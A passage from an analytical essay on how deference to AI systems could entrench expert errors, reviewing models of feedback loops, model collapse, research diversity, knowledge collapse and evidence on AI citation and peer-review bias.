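Whether a huge user base leads to lock-in depends on how far the AI's trust in each user falls. If the AI gave all its users together the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that people gave the AI's answers more weight than its stated confidence justified. If the AI instead allowed for correlation between users' errors, lock-in could happen at a lower λ₂. At a correlation of 0.2, for example, any number of people are equivalent to at most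 five independent ones, so lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 0.2. Nobody has measured which case is closest to the way companies train their models.

The AI in the model learns only from its users, while real AI systems also learn from trial reports and official statistics. But inside the model, even a steady supply of outside evidence would be outweighed by the exponentially growing echo of users' opinions, just as the users' own measurements are. Evidence could break the loop if people gave it more weight than an ordinary report. Allergists gave the LEAP trial more weight than any number of articles repeating the old advice, because it was a large randomised trial. Nobody in the model can do this, since they weigh reports only by stated confidence and a fixed level of trust. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion work against lock-in,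 but they leave open whether these are enough to prevent it.

### Simulated users and real ones

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. It also played an authority. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and announced its own, and the 100 agents then revised theirs. The four topics included whether a falling population is good for young people and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring earlier from the US Supreme Court. A stronger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. On every topic, the group converged on a score near 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on Ginsburg started out split, averaging near 0.5, but after 200 rounds almost all of them were close to 0.9.

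The instructions probably produced much of this convergence. They described the authority as an expert, set how much the agents should trust it, and required an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words. They also barred the agents from calling the subject complex. No agent received any evidence, and none of the four questions has a factual answer, so the simulation could not show a group converging on a falsehood. It does show that agents told to trust an authority will come to agree when the authority only summarises their views.

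The researchers looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT. It contains about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. The researchers used language models to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. A set of messages scored 1 for diversity if its concepts were all unrelated and 0 if they were identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

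If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4, but the results were mixed for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper model. Among that model's users, diversity rose on the main measure but fell when the researchers included every concept. It also fell on another measure of the moral, political and religious concepts alone. The researchers suggest that people may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but admit that this would not explain the gap in moral and political concepts.

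The researchers then checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human text. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards after all three switches. After the last GPT-3.5 switch, though, other measures gave unclear results and one rose. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two effects were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

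Even the clearest drops are weak evidence of a loop. A person who asks about fewer subjects may hold the same opinions as before. People can also use a new version differently for reasons unrelated to what it learned from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops happened. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their users, which could separate these explanations.

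### When people average instead of adding up

Lock-in happens in Qiu's model because people add the AI's confidence to their own. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies people who only average beliefs. Each person receives information only once, at the start, and it is noisy but right on average. In each round, she replaces her belief with a weighted average of her own belief and those of the people she listens to, which economists call the DeGroot rule. The best result the group could reach is the simple average of everyone's initial information.

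Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI that learns from people's beliefs and reports back to them:

*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *βᵢ*) Σ *Tᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*(*t*) + *βᵢ* *a*(*t*)

*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρ* *a*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) Σ *αᵢ* *pᵢ*(*t*)

Here *pᵢ* is person *i*'s belief, *Tᵢⱼ* is the weight she gives to person *j*, and *βᵢ* is how much she relies on the AI. The AI's answer is *a*. Its persistence, *ρ*, is the share of its old answer that it keeps in each round, so a low *ρ* means fast updating. The training weight *αᵢ* is the share of what the AI learns that comes from person *i*'s belief.

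Unequal training weights can distort the result even when everyone behaves the same way. In one example, two people each give 0.9 of their weight to themselves and 0.1 to the other. Both rely on the AI for half of their belief, and the AI's persistence is 0.5. Its training weights are 0.8 for the first person and 0.2 for the second. The first person's initial information suggests that the answer is 100 and the second's suggests 0, so the best estimate is 50, which they would reach without the AI. In the first round they talk only to each other, while the AI forms its first answer from their initial beliefs.

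| Round | First person | Second person | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 81 | 49 | 77 |
| 3 | 77.4 | 64.6 | 75.8 |
| Eventually | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The final consensus gives the first person's information a weight of 0.75 and the second person's 0.25, although the information was equally good. The two people agree completely, so neither has any sign that something went wrong. In practice, the first person would correspond to a group that publishes more text or that the AI's developers favour. Health agencies fit both descriptions, unlike a specialist with one dissenting paper.

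The paper's main result concerns how the speed of updating affects whether one set of training weights can improve learning in many different communities. This example does not illustrate that result. Slower updating would make the outcome here slightly worse, since a persistence of 0.9 would give weights of 0.78 and 0.22.

Acemoglu and colleagues model a majority and a minority who listen mostly to their own group. Without AI, the majority's information counts for more than its share of the population justifies. An AI could correct this by giving the minority's beliefs extra weight, but the right amount depends on how separate the groups are and how heavily each relies on the AI, and the designers don't know either exactly. They prove that if the AI updates slowly enough, some choices of training weights are sure to do better than having no AI across the whole range of possible conditions.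 Above a certain speed, essentially no choice is. A fast-updating AI stays close to current beliefs, which the groups' internal conversations and its own earlier answers have already distorted, and it feeds the distortion back to the groups.

The theorem sets a very demanding standard, because the same weights must help whether each group relies on the AI hardly at all or almost completely, and across a wide range of segregation. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, the range in the proof includes cases where people are more than 40 times as likely to have links within their group as outside it. An AI that updates quickly could still improve learning in a particular community. The model also leaves out the main benefit of speed, because no new evidence arrives after the start. A chatbot that updates quickly would have told parents about the LEAP results sooner, so slowing it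 down to weaken the loop would also delay news of such findings.

The paper's result on biased training depends less on such a range. Suppose again that the majority is twice the size of the minority and that both groups rely on the AI equally. The majority's proportionate share of the training weight would be two thirds. If it receives more than 80 per cent of the weight, learning is always worse than with no AI.

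Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with local ones. In this version of their model there are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about one of them. For example, a farming town might know about crops and a port about fish. Each local AI covers one topic and learns only from the group informed about it, and that group also relies on the AI more than the other group does. Local AIs always improve learning compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic, because a single set of weights cannot favour both the farming town on crops and the port on fish.

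Much of this advantage comes from assuming that the designers know who is informed. When experts are wrong, people often disagree about who that is. An AI trained only on infection-control specialists in March 2020 would have denied that COVID-19 was airborne, while one trained on aerosol physicists would have said it was. An AI trained only on American allergists in 2003 would probably have repeated the Academy's advice.

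Another model suggests that AI might even dampen errors. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors die out and when they grow without limit. With simpler letters than theirs, errors die out if this number is below 1:

(1 − *c*) × [(1 − *u*) × *g* + *u* × (1 − *f*)]

In each round, people check and drop a share *c* of errors, while gossip and sharing multiply errors by *g*. People get a share *u* of their information from AI, and somebody filters out a share *f* of the AI's errors before they spread. Without AI, if *c* is 0.2 and *g* is 1.5, each error leads to an average of 1.2 errors in the next round, so errors grow. If people get 60 per cent of their information from an unfiltered AI, that average falls to 0.96 and errors die out.

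Bos and Bosi conclude the opposite, that heavier use of AI calls for stronger filtering. But if errors would die out in a society without AI, their formula never requires any filtering, however much AI people use. This is because the AI in their model averages its old errors with society's and never makes them worse, whereas people can exaggerate information when they share it.

These models differ mainly in what they assume people do when an AI agrees with them. Confidence can grow without limit if people count the AI's agreement as further evidence, as in Qiu's model, but not if they treat it as one opinion to be averaged with others. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they had a chatbot, even though half of its advice was wrong, which gives some support to Qiu's assumption. But they were using it for the first time on a puzzle, and nobody has tested whether confidence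 keeps rising over many rounds.

### How much text AI writes

The loop also requires AI-written text to enter models' training data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use for training. They corrected for detection errors, partly by checking how often the programs flagged pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text. They estimated that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or revised. Since January 2025 the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

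AI text is much less common on the pages that models treat as authoritative. It appeared on 29.5 per cent of .com pages but only about 6 per cent of US government and university pages (.gov and .edu addresses). It was also rarer on the sites with the most important inbound links (11.6 per cent) than on the least connected sites (27.5 per cent). If models favour official sources, they are learning from less AI text than the overall figure suggests. AI text was almost twice as common on English-only pages as on pages with no English, so the loop may be stronger in English.

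Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for a sudden rise in words that chatbots overuse, such as "delves", and estimated that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model. Creston Brooks and colleagues set AI detectors to flag 1 per cent of Wikipedia articles from before ChatGPT, and found that they flagged about 5 per cent of new English articles in August 2024. New articles are a tiny part of Wikipedia. Both figures date from 2024 and may be higher now. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9 per cent, mostly in small local papers.

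None of these figures measures how many claims came from AI. They include scientists who asked a chatbot to improve the English in a report of their own experiment, which adds AI wording to the record but no false impression of agreement. They also miss writers who take their facts from a chatbot but write every word themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes his own article about them. A detector would not flag the article, even though the model chose the films. The journalist who wrote about peanuts and school lunches could have done the same. The paper adds that people already copied from the top Google results this way, but that AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

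### Models that cite AI-written sources

A chatbot that searches the web can double count without retraining, by citing AI-written pages as sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search engines with 712 general questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program found AI-generated pages among the sources cited by all four.

The *Guardian* reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A reader who checked ChatGPT's answer against that source might have thought she was consulting a reference work, but she would have been comparing one model's output with another's.

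These cases show only part of the loop, because neither the audit nor the newspaper traced a false claim from a model's answer to a web page, and from there into a later model's answer as support. *RAG Collapse* used simulations instead, and found that a model's responses collapse when it wrote the pages it retrieves.

AI-written pages may be at least as accurate as the ones they replace. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) used an AI judge to check 10,000 highly ranked Google results for 1,000 questions, and only about 52 per cent of them matched the known answer. AI text could therefore raise the average accuracy of search results while reducing the number of independent sources behind them.

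### Model collapse and the replies to it

The best-known warning about models learning from their own output concerns *model collapse*. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the two stages they described as early collapse, in which models lose the rarest information, and late collapse, in which their output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

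The first stage is the one that matters for dissent, because a correct but unpopular claim is usually rare in the training text and would be among the first things to disappear. The observation of bacteria in the stomach was a rare claim of this kind before 1979.

The standard reply is that developers keep their human-written text when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models avoid collapse if each generation's text is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. This holds even when human text becomes a very small share of the data. If every generation adds as much text as the original collection contained, human text makes up only a tenth of the total after nine generations. *Position* (2025), a review of the dispute, points out that errors do not grow without limit under these conditions, even as the human share falls towards zero.

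*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) disputes this reply. It proves, for a simplified kind of model, that mixing in synthetic data does lasting damage unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing. But it uses a different test from the reply. It compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. A model can do worse on that comparison without getting steadily worse from one generation to the next. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) partly supports the reply. It proves that accumulating data prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse even when data accumulates.

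Events since 2024 favour the reply. AI text has spread to about a quarter of web pages, and the leading models have become more capable. Most of the model families that Wright and colleagues tested also gave more varied answers over time. Developers filter their training data, which may partly explain this.

However, preventing model collapse does not prevent double counting. Human text from 2003 would have contained the Academy's advice thousands of times, so a developer who kept all that text would have kept the error too. A model can write fluently and reproduce rare facts but still treat ten thousand copies of one recommendation as strong support for it.

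Experts who review evidence formally are harder to mislead by repetition. A committee that counts randomised trials gives no weight to articles that merely repeat a claim, however many there are. In 2008 the Academy withdrew its peanut advice for lack of evidence, despite how often people had repeated it. Double counting is more likely to affect experts when they rely on a view's reputation. For example, a funder might ask a chatbot whether a question is settled before deciding whether to pay for a trial. Double counting would also do more damage if people who trusted the AI's answer gathered less evidence of their own, because committees would then have fewer trials to count.

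## Whether shared answers narrow what gets investigated

A committee can weigh trials correctly and still keep a mistaken recommendation if nobody has run the trial that would expose it. What researchers choose to investigate can differ from what they believe. An allergist in 2003 could have thought that the Academy was probably right about peanuts and still spent five years testing whether it was wrong. Deference to AI could therefore slow the discovery of errors, without making any expert's opinion less accurate, if it led researchers to work on the same likely answer or to collect less evidence of any kind.

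### Dividing the work

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) is the classic discussion of how a field should spread its researchers across rival ideas. Kitcher saw that a field can do badly even when every scientist in it makes a sensible choice.

Suppose ten laboratories want to find the cause of ulcers. They all think there is a 70 per cent chance that it is acid and a 30 per cent chance that it is an infection. Each laboratory that studies the true cause has a 40 per cent chance of proving it, independently of the others. If all ten study acid, the chance that at least one finds the cause is 0.7 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or about 70 per cent. If six study acid and four study infection, the chance rises to about 93 per cent, because four laboratories are testing an idea that all ten still think is probably false.

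Kitcher thought that ambition could produce such a split. According to *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, a summary on a discussion forum, he argued that scientists who want credit for a discovery are more likely than those who only want the truth to take up plausible ideas that others neglect. In the example, a laboratory that studies acid alongside nine others has a 7 per cent chance of making the discovery first. If it switches to infection, where it has no rivals, its chance rises to 12 per cent. A second laboratory would also gain by switching, but a third would not. The field therefore ends up with an eight–two split and an 88 per cent chance of finding the cause, which is most of the possible improvement.

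This result depends on the models' assumptions. The philosopher Michael Weisberg writes on a page about his research, also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon got qualitatively different behaviour when they slightly changed two assumptions in models of this kind. He concludes that the models cannot show that competition for credit produces the best split. One reason for caution is that the modelled scientists know how many others are working on each project, which real scientists often don't.

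All ten laboratories already think acid is the most likely cause, so a chatbot that gives the same answer does harm only if it makes them too sure. If they come to believe that the chance that an infection is the cause is 3 per cent instead of 30, a laboratory that switches to studying infection expects only a 1.2 per cent chance of making the discovery, so none will switch. The double counting described earlier could cause this overconfidence. A laboratory could instead ask the chatbot which neglected idea most deserves a test, and the answer might be very useful. But if all ten ask the same model and take the same suggestion, they will all move to that idea and neglect acid.

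### Sharing results too quickly

Researchers can also abandon a good idea together because they all see the same discouraging results. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) studies this with a model in which each researcher uses whichever of two treatments, one old and one new, she thinks is better. She revises her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Researchers already know how well the old treatment works, so using it produces no evidence about the new one. If everyone goes back to the old treatment, the field never learns that the new one was better.

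In Zollman's example, four researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Only the last two try it. The treatment really is better, but each of these two has a 40 per cent chance of getting a mildly discouraging result, so there is a 16 per cent chance that both do. If that happens and all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic lowers her estimate to 46 per cent and stops trying the treatment. If she had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to 56 per cent and she would have continued.

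Zollman then simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers. Groups arranged in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often than groups where everyone saw all the results, but took much longer.

A simple calculation shows the same effect. Suppose a new treatment works for 60 per cent of patients and the old one for 50 per cent. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on one patient, pool their results, and abandon it if four or fewer patients recover. They wrongly abandon it 17 per cent of the time. Now suppose they work as two separate groups of five, each of which abandons the treatment after two or fewer recoveries. Each group makes the mistake 32 per cent of the time, but both make it only 10 per cent of the time. In the other 90 per cent of cases, at least one group keeps using the new treatment and may later have enough evidence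 to persuade the other.

The drawback of separation is that bad treatments are also more likely to stay in use. If the new treatment works for only 40 per cent of patients, the ten doctors who pool their results will continue with it 37 per cent of the time. With two separate groups, at least one group will continue with it 53 per cent of the time.

The benefit also disappears when evidence is plentiful. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions. His treatments had worked 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time, so they were extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each collected 1,000 results per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and zero from 52.5 per cent upwards. Larger groups gained little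 from the ring even at Zollman's original rates. When all members of a 100-researcher group saw every result, 99.1 per cent of groups found the better treatment, in 20 rounds on average. Rings of the same size always found it but took 1,977 rounds on average.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when there are few researchers, small batches of results and treatments of nearly equal quality. The example of the ten doctors depends on tiny batches. If each doctor treated ten patients instead of one, and they abandoned the treatment only when 40 per cent or fewer recovered, pooling their results would lead them to abandon it less than once in 10,000 times. In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues call cutting communication "a robustly poor recommendation". They prefer that some stubborn or exploratory researchers keep testing both treatments.

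The reply is convincing about communication, and it fits the peanut case, where the effect was large enough for one good trial to show it. The danger there was that nobody would run the trial, and slower communication would not have prevented that. But in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, a field needs a variety of opinions for a while to settle on the right one.

AI could reduce that variety more directly than shared results do. Zollman's researchers share their data but start with different opinions, which is why two of the four try the new treatment. If all four had first asked a chatbot and adopted its estimate of, say, 45 per cent, none of them would have tried it. Giving every researcher the same verdict is therefore a much greater threat than giving them the same data.

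### Good answers that reduce the supply of evidence

The danger discussed so far comes from everyone making the same choice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), describes another danger, in which people stop producing evidence because AI advice is so good.

In the model, a successful decision needs two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge* is useful to everyone, such as how allergies develop. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns one case, such as what a particular child has eaten and how she reacted. A doctor who works hard on a case learns about that patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to general knowledge. She ignores this benefit to others when deciding how hard to work, because her own contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her.

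AI supplies the context-specific knowledge. As its advice improves, doctors gain less from working on a case themselves, so they work less and add less to general knowledge. This happens even if no model ever retrains on text that AI has influenced. With simpler letters than theirs, general knowledge changes from one period to the next like this:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *kE*) + *v*

Here *X* is the precision of general knowledge now and *X*′ is its precision in the next period. *E* is everyone's total effort, and *k* is the amount of general knowledge that each unit of effort produces. *v* represents change in the world, such as new diseases, which makes old knowledge less useful.

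The outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists call its elasticity. A 10 per cent fall in the reward for extra effort cuts effort by 10 per cent at an elasticity of 1, and by about a third at an elasticity of 4. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove that general knowledge can collapse in a self-reinforcing way only if the elasticity is above 4.

The number 4 comes from the case where general knowledge, *X*, is already scarce. The effort needed to maintain it is then proportional to *X*², so maintaining half as much takes only a quarter of the effort. But people also choose to make less effort, because context-specific knowledge is less useful without general knowledge to interpret it. If the elasticity is 2, halving *X* cuts their effort to a half, which is more than the quarter needed, so general knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their effort falls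 to an eighth, and general knowledge shrinks further.

When the elasticity is above 4, a society with moderately accurate AI can end up with either plenty of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it had at the start. If the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge always vanishes in the long run. When the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge never collapses, but more accurate AI still reduces it. This milder result is probably more relevant to expert error, because it does not require people to be so sensitive to rewards.

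The link to entrenchment is still indirect. People in the model know exactly how uncertain their knowledge is, so a society that has lost its general knowledge is ignorant but not confidently wrong. However, it has also lost the means of noticing a mistake. For example, an allergist who took an AI's advice on every patient would have had less reason to wonder why children who avoided peanuts kept developing the allergy.

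The model also differs from Zollman's in that better sharing of general knowledge always helps, because it makes everyone's effort more worthwhile. In Zollman's model, sharing can do harm because researchers stop experimenting once unlucky results have convinced them all of the wrong answer.

The political scientist Andrew Peterson had already used the phrase "knowledge collapse" in a 2024 paper. In his account, people choose between traditional research and AI answers. Traditional research costs more but can turn up unusual ideas, while AI answers cluster around common ones. As more people choose AI, unusual ideas drop out of public knowledge. People can still pay for traditional research if they think rare ideas are valuable, so the outcome depends partly on whether they realise what they are missing. Peterson's version is closer to the problem of dissent, because a society could know very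 precisely how acid affects ulcers while losing track of the idea that bacteria cause them.

### Objections to the collapse model

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) accepts that AI could reduce the incentive to produce shared knowledge, but doubts that collapse is likely and points out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have to keep up their skills to satisfy licensing bodies, avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine gives good answers. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar themselves note that compulsory medical training makes effort less elastic. An elasticity above 4 therefore seems unlikely for doctors, and more plausible for volunteers who answer strangers' questions online.

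Another objection is that AI can add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi's main example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and makes new information available to all biologists. They say the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI contributes nothing. However, the original paper includes an extension in which AI generates new data. The same pattern appears as long as these data are not a perfect substitute for human effort, though some general knowledge always survives. The disagreement is therefore about how much AI contributes, which may differ greatly between protein structures and infant feeding.

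Kallel and El Louadi also argue that people may spend the time AI saves them on harder problems, and that AI can help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Either could add to public evidence even if people worked less on each case. Field studies show that AI makes some workers more productive, but Kallel and El Louadi accept that these studies do not measure what happens to shared knowledge.

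Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who all choose the same effort, and that generations never overlap. Real fields include enthusiasts who would investigate a question whatever the reward, and older researchers who pass on what they know. One determined team may be enough to correct an error, so this objection matters more for entrenchment than for the average level of knowledge.

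### Scientists who use AI

The largest study of AI's effect on research topics is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

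Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research leaders about 1.4 years sooner. These gaps partly reflect who chooses to use AI, but there were also gaps between users and non-users whose early careers were similar.

The researchers placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely random batches of papers were spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63 per cent less widely than batches of other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less often, so AI papers were less likely to lead to exchanges among later researchers. Hao and colleagues compare the result to climbers all taking the same route up one popular mountain.

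The 4.63 per cent figure is a difference between AI papers and other papers, and AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total. The figure therefore does not show that scientists as a whole now study fewer topics, although the study is often taken to show that AI is shrinking science. AI papers could have reduced the overall range of topics only if scientists gave up more varied work to write them. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

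The study also does not measure deference. Most of its data come from before ChatGPT, when scientists used AI mainly to find patterns in data, and its results for the years since 2023 are preliminary. It would count a scientist as not using AI if they asked a chatbot which hypothesis to test but did not mention this in the abstract.

The study is better evidence for another way AI could narrow research. Researchers used AI mainly on topics with a lot of data, and a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. This matters for expert error because accepted practice determines what data exist. In 2003 a researcher could have found plenty of records of children with peanut allergy, but few of high-risk babies who had eaten peanut early, because doctors had told parents not to feed it to them. Analyzing the existing records therefore could not have replaced the trial.

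*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Research that adopted AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and two of citation impact, though the scores depended heavily on how researchers used AI. Work that adapted AI closely to a scientific field did especially well on one of the novelty measures.

The two studies can both be right. The first chemist and the first geologist to apply a new kind of neural network in their fields have each written a novel paper. If hundreds of others then apply the same method to the best available data, each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers remain similar to one another. Variety across papers matters more for correcting errors than the novelty of a typical paper, because applying a new method to an accepted theory does not test rival theories.

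### Questions that people stop asking in public

In the collapse model, people contribute less to shared knowledge when AI gives them good private answers. Something like this has happened on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with places where access was restricted. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite similar research on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

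These comparisons make it fairly likely that ChatGPT caused much of the decline, but it is less clear how much knowledge was lost. Some of the missing questions probably had answers on the site already. Programmers may also still be solving new problems, as Kallel and El Louadi point out, but recording the solutions in private chats or company documents, where fewer people can use them.

Moving questions from public forums to chatbots could make errors harder to find, because people who see a public question learn that a problem exists. If a hundred parents post on a forum that their children reacted to peanut despite having avoided it, a doctor who reads the forum may start to doubt the advice to avoid it. If each parent asks a chatbot instead, only the company that runs it can see the pattern. The company might spot it much sooner than a doctor would, since it has far more conversations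 to search, but it would have to look and then tell somebody.

Programming is also a poor model for medical advice. When an answer is wrong, a programmer usually finds out within minutes because the code fails. The fall in activity on Stack Overflow therefore shows that people will stop contributing to a public store of knowledge, but it doesn't show that errors in it last longer.

### Cheaper tests of unlikely ideas

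AI could also widen research by making unusual projects cheaper. Suppose an unorthodox claim has a 2 per cent chance of being right, and proving it would be worth £100 million to patients. A trial is then worth up to £2 million. A funder should refuse to pay £3 million for it, but should agree if AI halves the cost to £1.5 million. If the funder also asks a chatbot about the claim and concludes that its chance is only 1 per cent, the trial is worth only £1 million and the gain disappears. In this simple calculation, halving confidence in the claim exactly offsets halving the cost of testing it. A referee who relied on AI to review the proposal could block the trial in the same way.

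AI makes ideas easier to test in some fields than in others. It can search the literature, write software and analyse existing data quickly and cheaply, so a mathematician or an astronomer with an odd idea may be able to test it in a week. It helps much less with a trial like LEAP, which had to follow infants for years. The savings are therefore likely to be greatest where data are already plentiful, which is also where Hao and colleagues found AI papers concentrated.

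Literature searches may be an exception, because they could help with old medical errors. A sceptical doctor in 1970 with today's tools could have collected a century of scattered reports of stomach bacteria in an afternoon and seen how often they recurred. But she would have had to ask for the reports themselves. If she had asked what causes ulcers, the answer would probably have been acid, and if she had asked about the bacteria, she might have been told they were contaminants.

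Warren discovered the bacteria while examining stomach samples, and his discovery was the kind of by-product that the collapse model describes. A program trained on his profession's opinions might have filtered out the bacteria before he saw them, but one that flagged anything unusual might have found them years earlier, in thousands of samples that no pathologist had time to examine closely.

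## What a dissenter with a correct claim would face

After Warren saw bacteria in his samples, he and Marshall still had to get other people to read their work, publish it and follow it up. Under premise 5, deference to AI would make such steps harder. An AI model could penalise a dissenter with a correct claim in at least five ways. From mildest to most severe, it could leave the claim out of its summaries, describe it as fringe, rate it poorly for a journal or funder, label it misinformation, or give a damaging account of the dissenter to people who look her up. There is a fair amount of evidence on ratings and the choice of references, but very little on the rest.

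### Left out or called fringe

No study seems to have measured how often AI summaries omit a correct dissenting claim. The closest evidence is about which papers models cite. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models in four fields. Depending on the model, the median genuine reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, while the median paper in those fields had 50 to 100. A new paper that contradicts its field has almost no citations. But scholars also prefer well-known papers, so this comparison overstates the models' effect.

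In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from 2025 language technology conferences, removed about 64,000 passages that cited other work, and asked six models to write replacements with real references. The models chose more famous papers than the human authors had, especially when endorsing a claim, where the models' choices had up to about 4.5 times as many citations. The models were also less critical, using 11 to 17 per cent of citations to disagree with the cited work or contrast it with the author's own, compared with 19 per cent for the human authors. Where the human sentence was critical, the model's version endorsed the cited work in 12 to 31 per cent of cases, and the opposite change was rare. Letting one model search the web made almost no difference.

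The models were given only the neighbouring sentences and a few details about the paper, so they often had to guess what the author wanted to criticise. Guessing alone does not explain why five of the six endorsed other work more often than people did. But many of the contrasts the models left out were probably mild, such as a remark that the author's program scored higher than an older one, so the study provides little evidence about how models treat a challenge to a whole field.

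There also seems to be no direct evidence on whether models call correct dissenting claims fringe. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested whether models retreat from the scientific consensus when a user doubts it, and found that they tend to do the opposite, though not uniformly. But tests like this use questions on which the consensus is right, so a model that called every unorthodox claim fringe would do very well on them.

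### Low scores from AI reviewers

Conferences already use AI to review papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, ran AI reviews on all 22,977 main submissions to its 2026 meeting. Some reviewers also use chatbots on their own initiative. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, that AI generated 21 per cent of the reviews for another conference, ICLR.

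*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) has the most relevant measurement for dissenters. It compares the scores that nine downloadable AI models gave to papers, mostly in computer science, with how disruptive each paper later proved. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. Human reviewers gave slightly lower scores to papers that turned out to be disruptive, with a correlation of −0.09. For the model with the strongest effect, the correlation was −0.21. Even that accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in scores, and a paper can be disruptive without contradicting anyone.

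The same study reports that models' scores rose slightly with a paper's novelty while people's scores fell, which would favour dissenters. But the standard measure of novelty gives lower numbers to more novel papers, which combine their sources in more unusual ways. If Akella and colleagues did not reverse the scale, the models gave slightly higher scores to less novel papers.

Other comparisons suggest that AI reviewers judge papers differently from people, which could hurt a dissenter or help her. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave higher ratings to papers that ICLR accepted than to those it rejected, but comparatively low ratings to the papers it chose for talks. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), human reviewers emphasised novelty and clarity, while GPT-5-mini emphasised empirical rigour. A dissenter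 with strong data and an unpopular idea might therefore prefer the model. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) suggests that models seldom give low scores partly because they treat every topic as important, whereas people in a field have views about what is worth studying. This might also help her, but not much at a journal with room for only a few papers, because competing papers would score well too.

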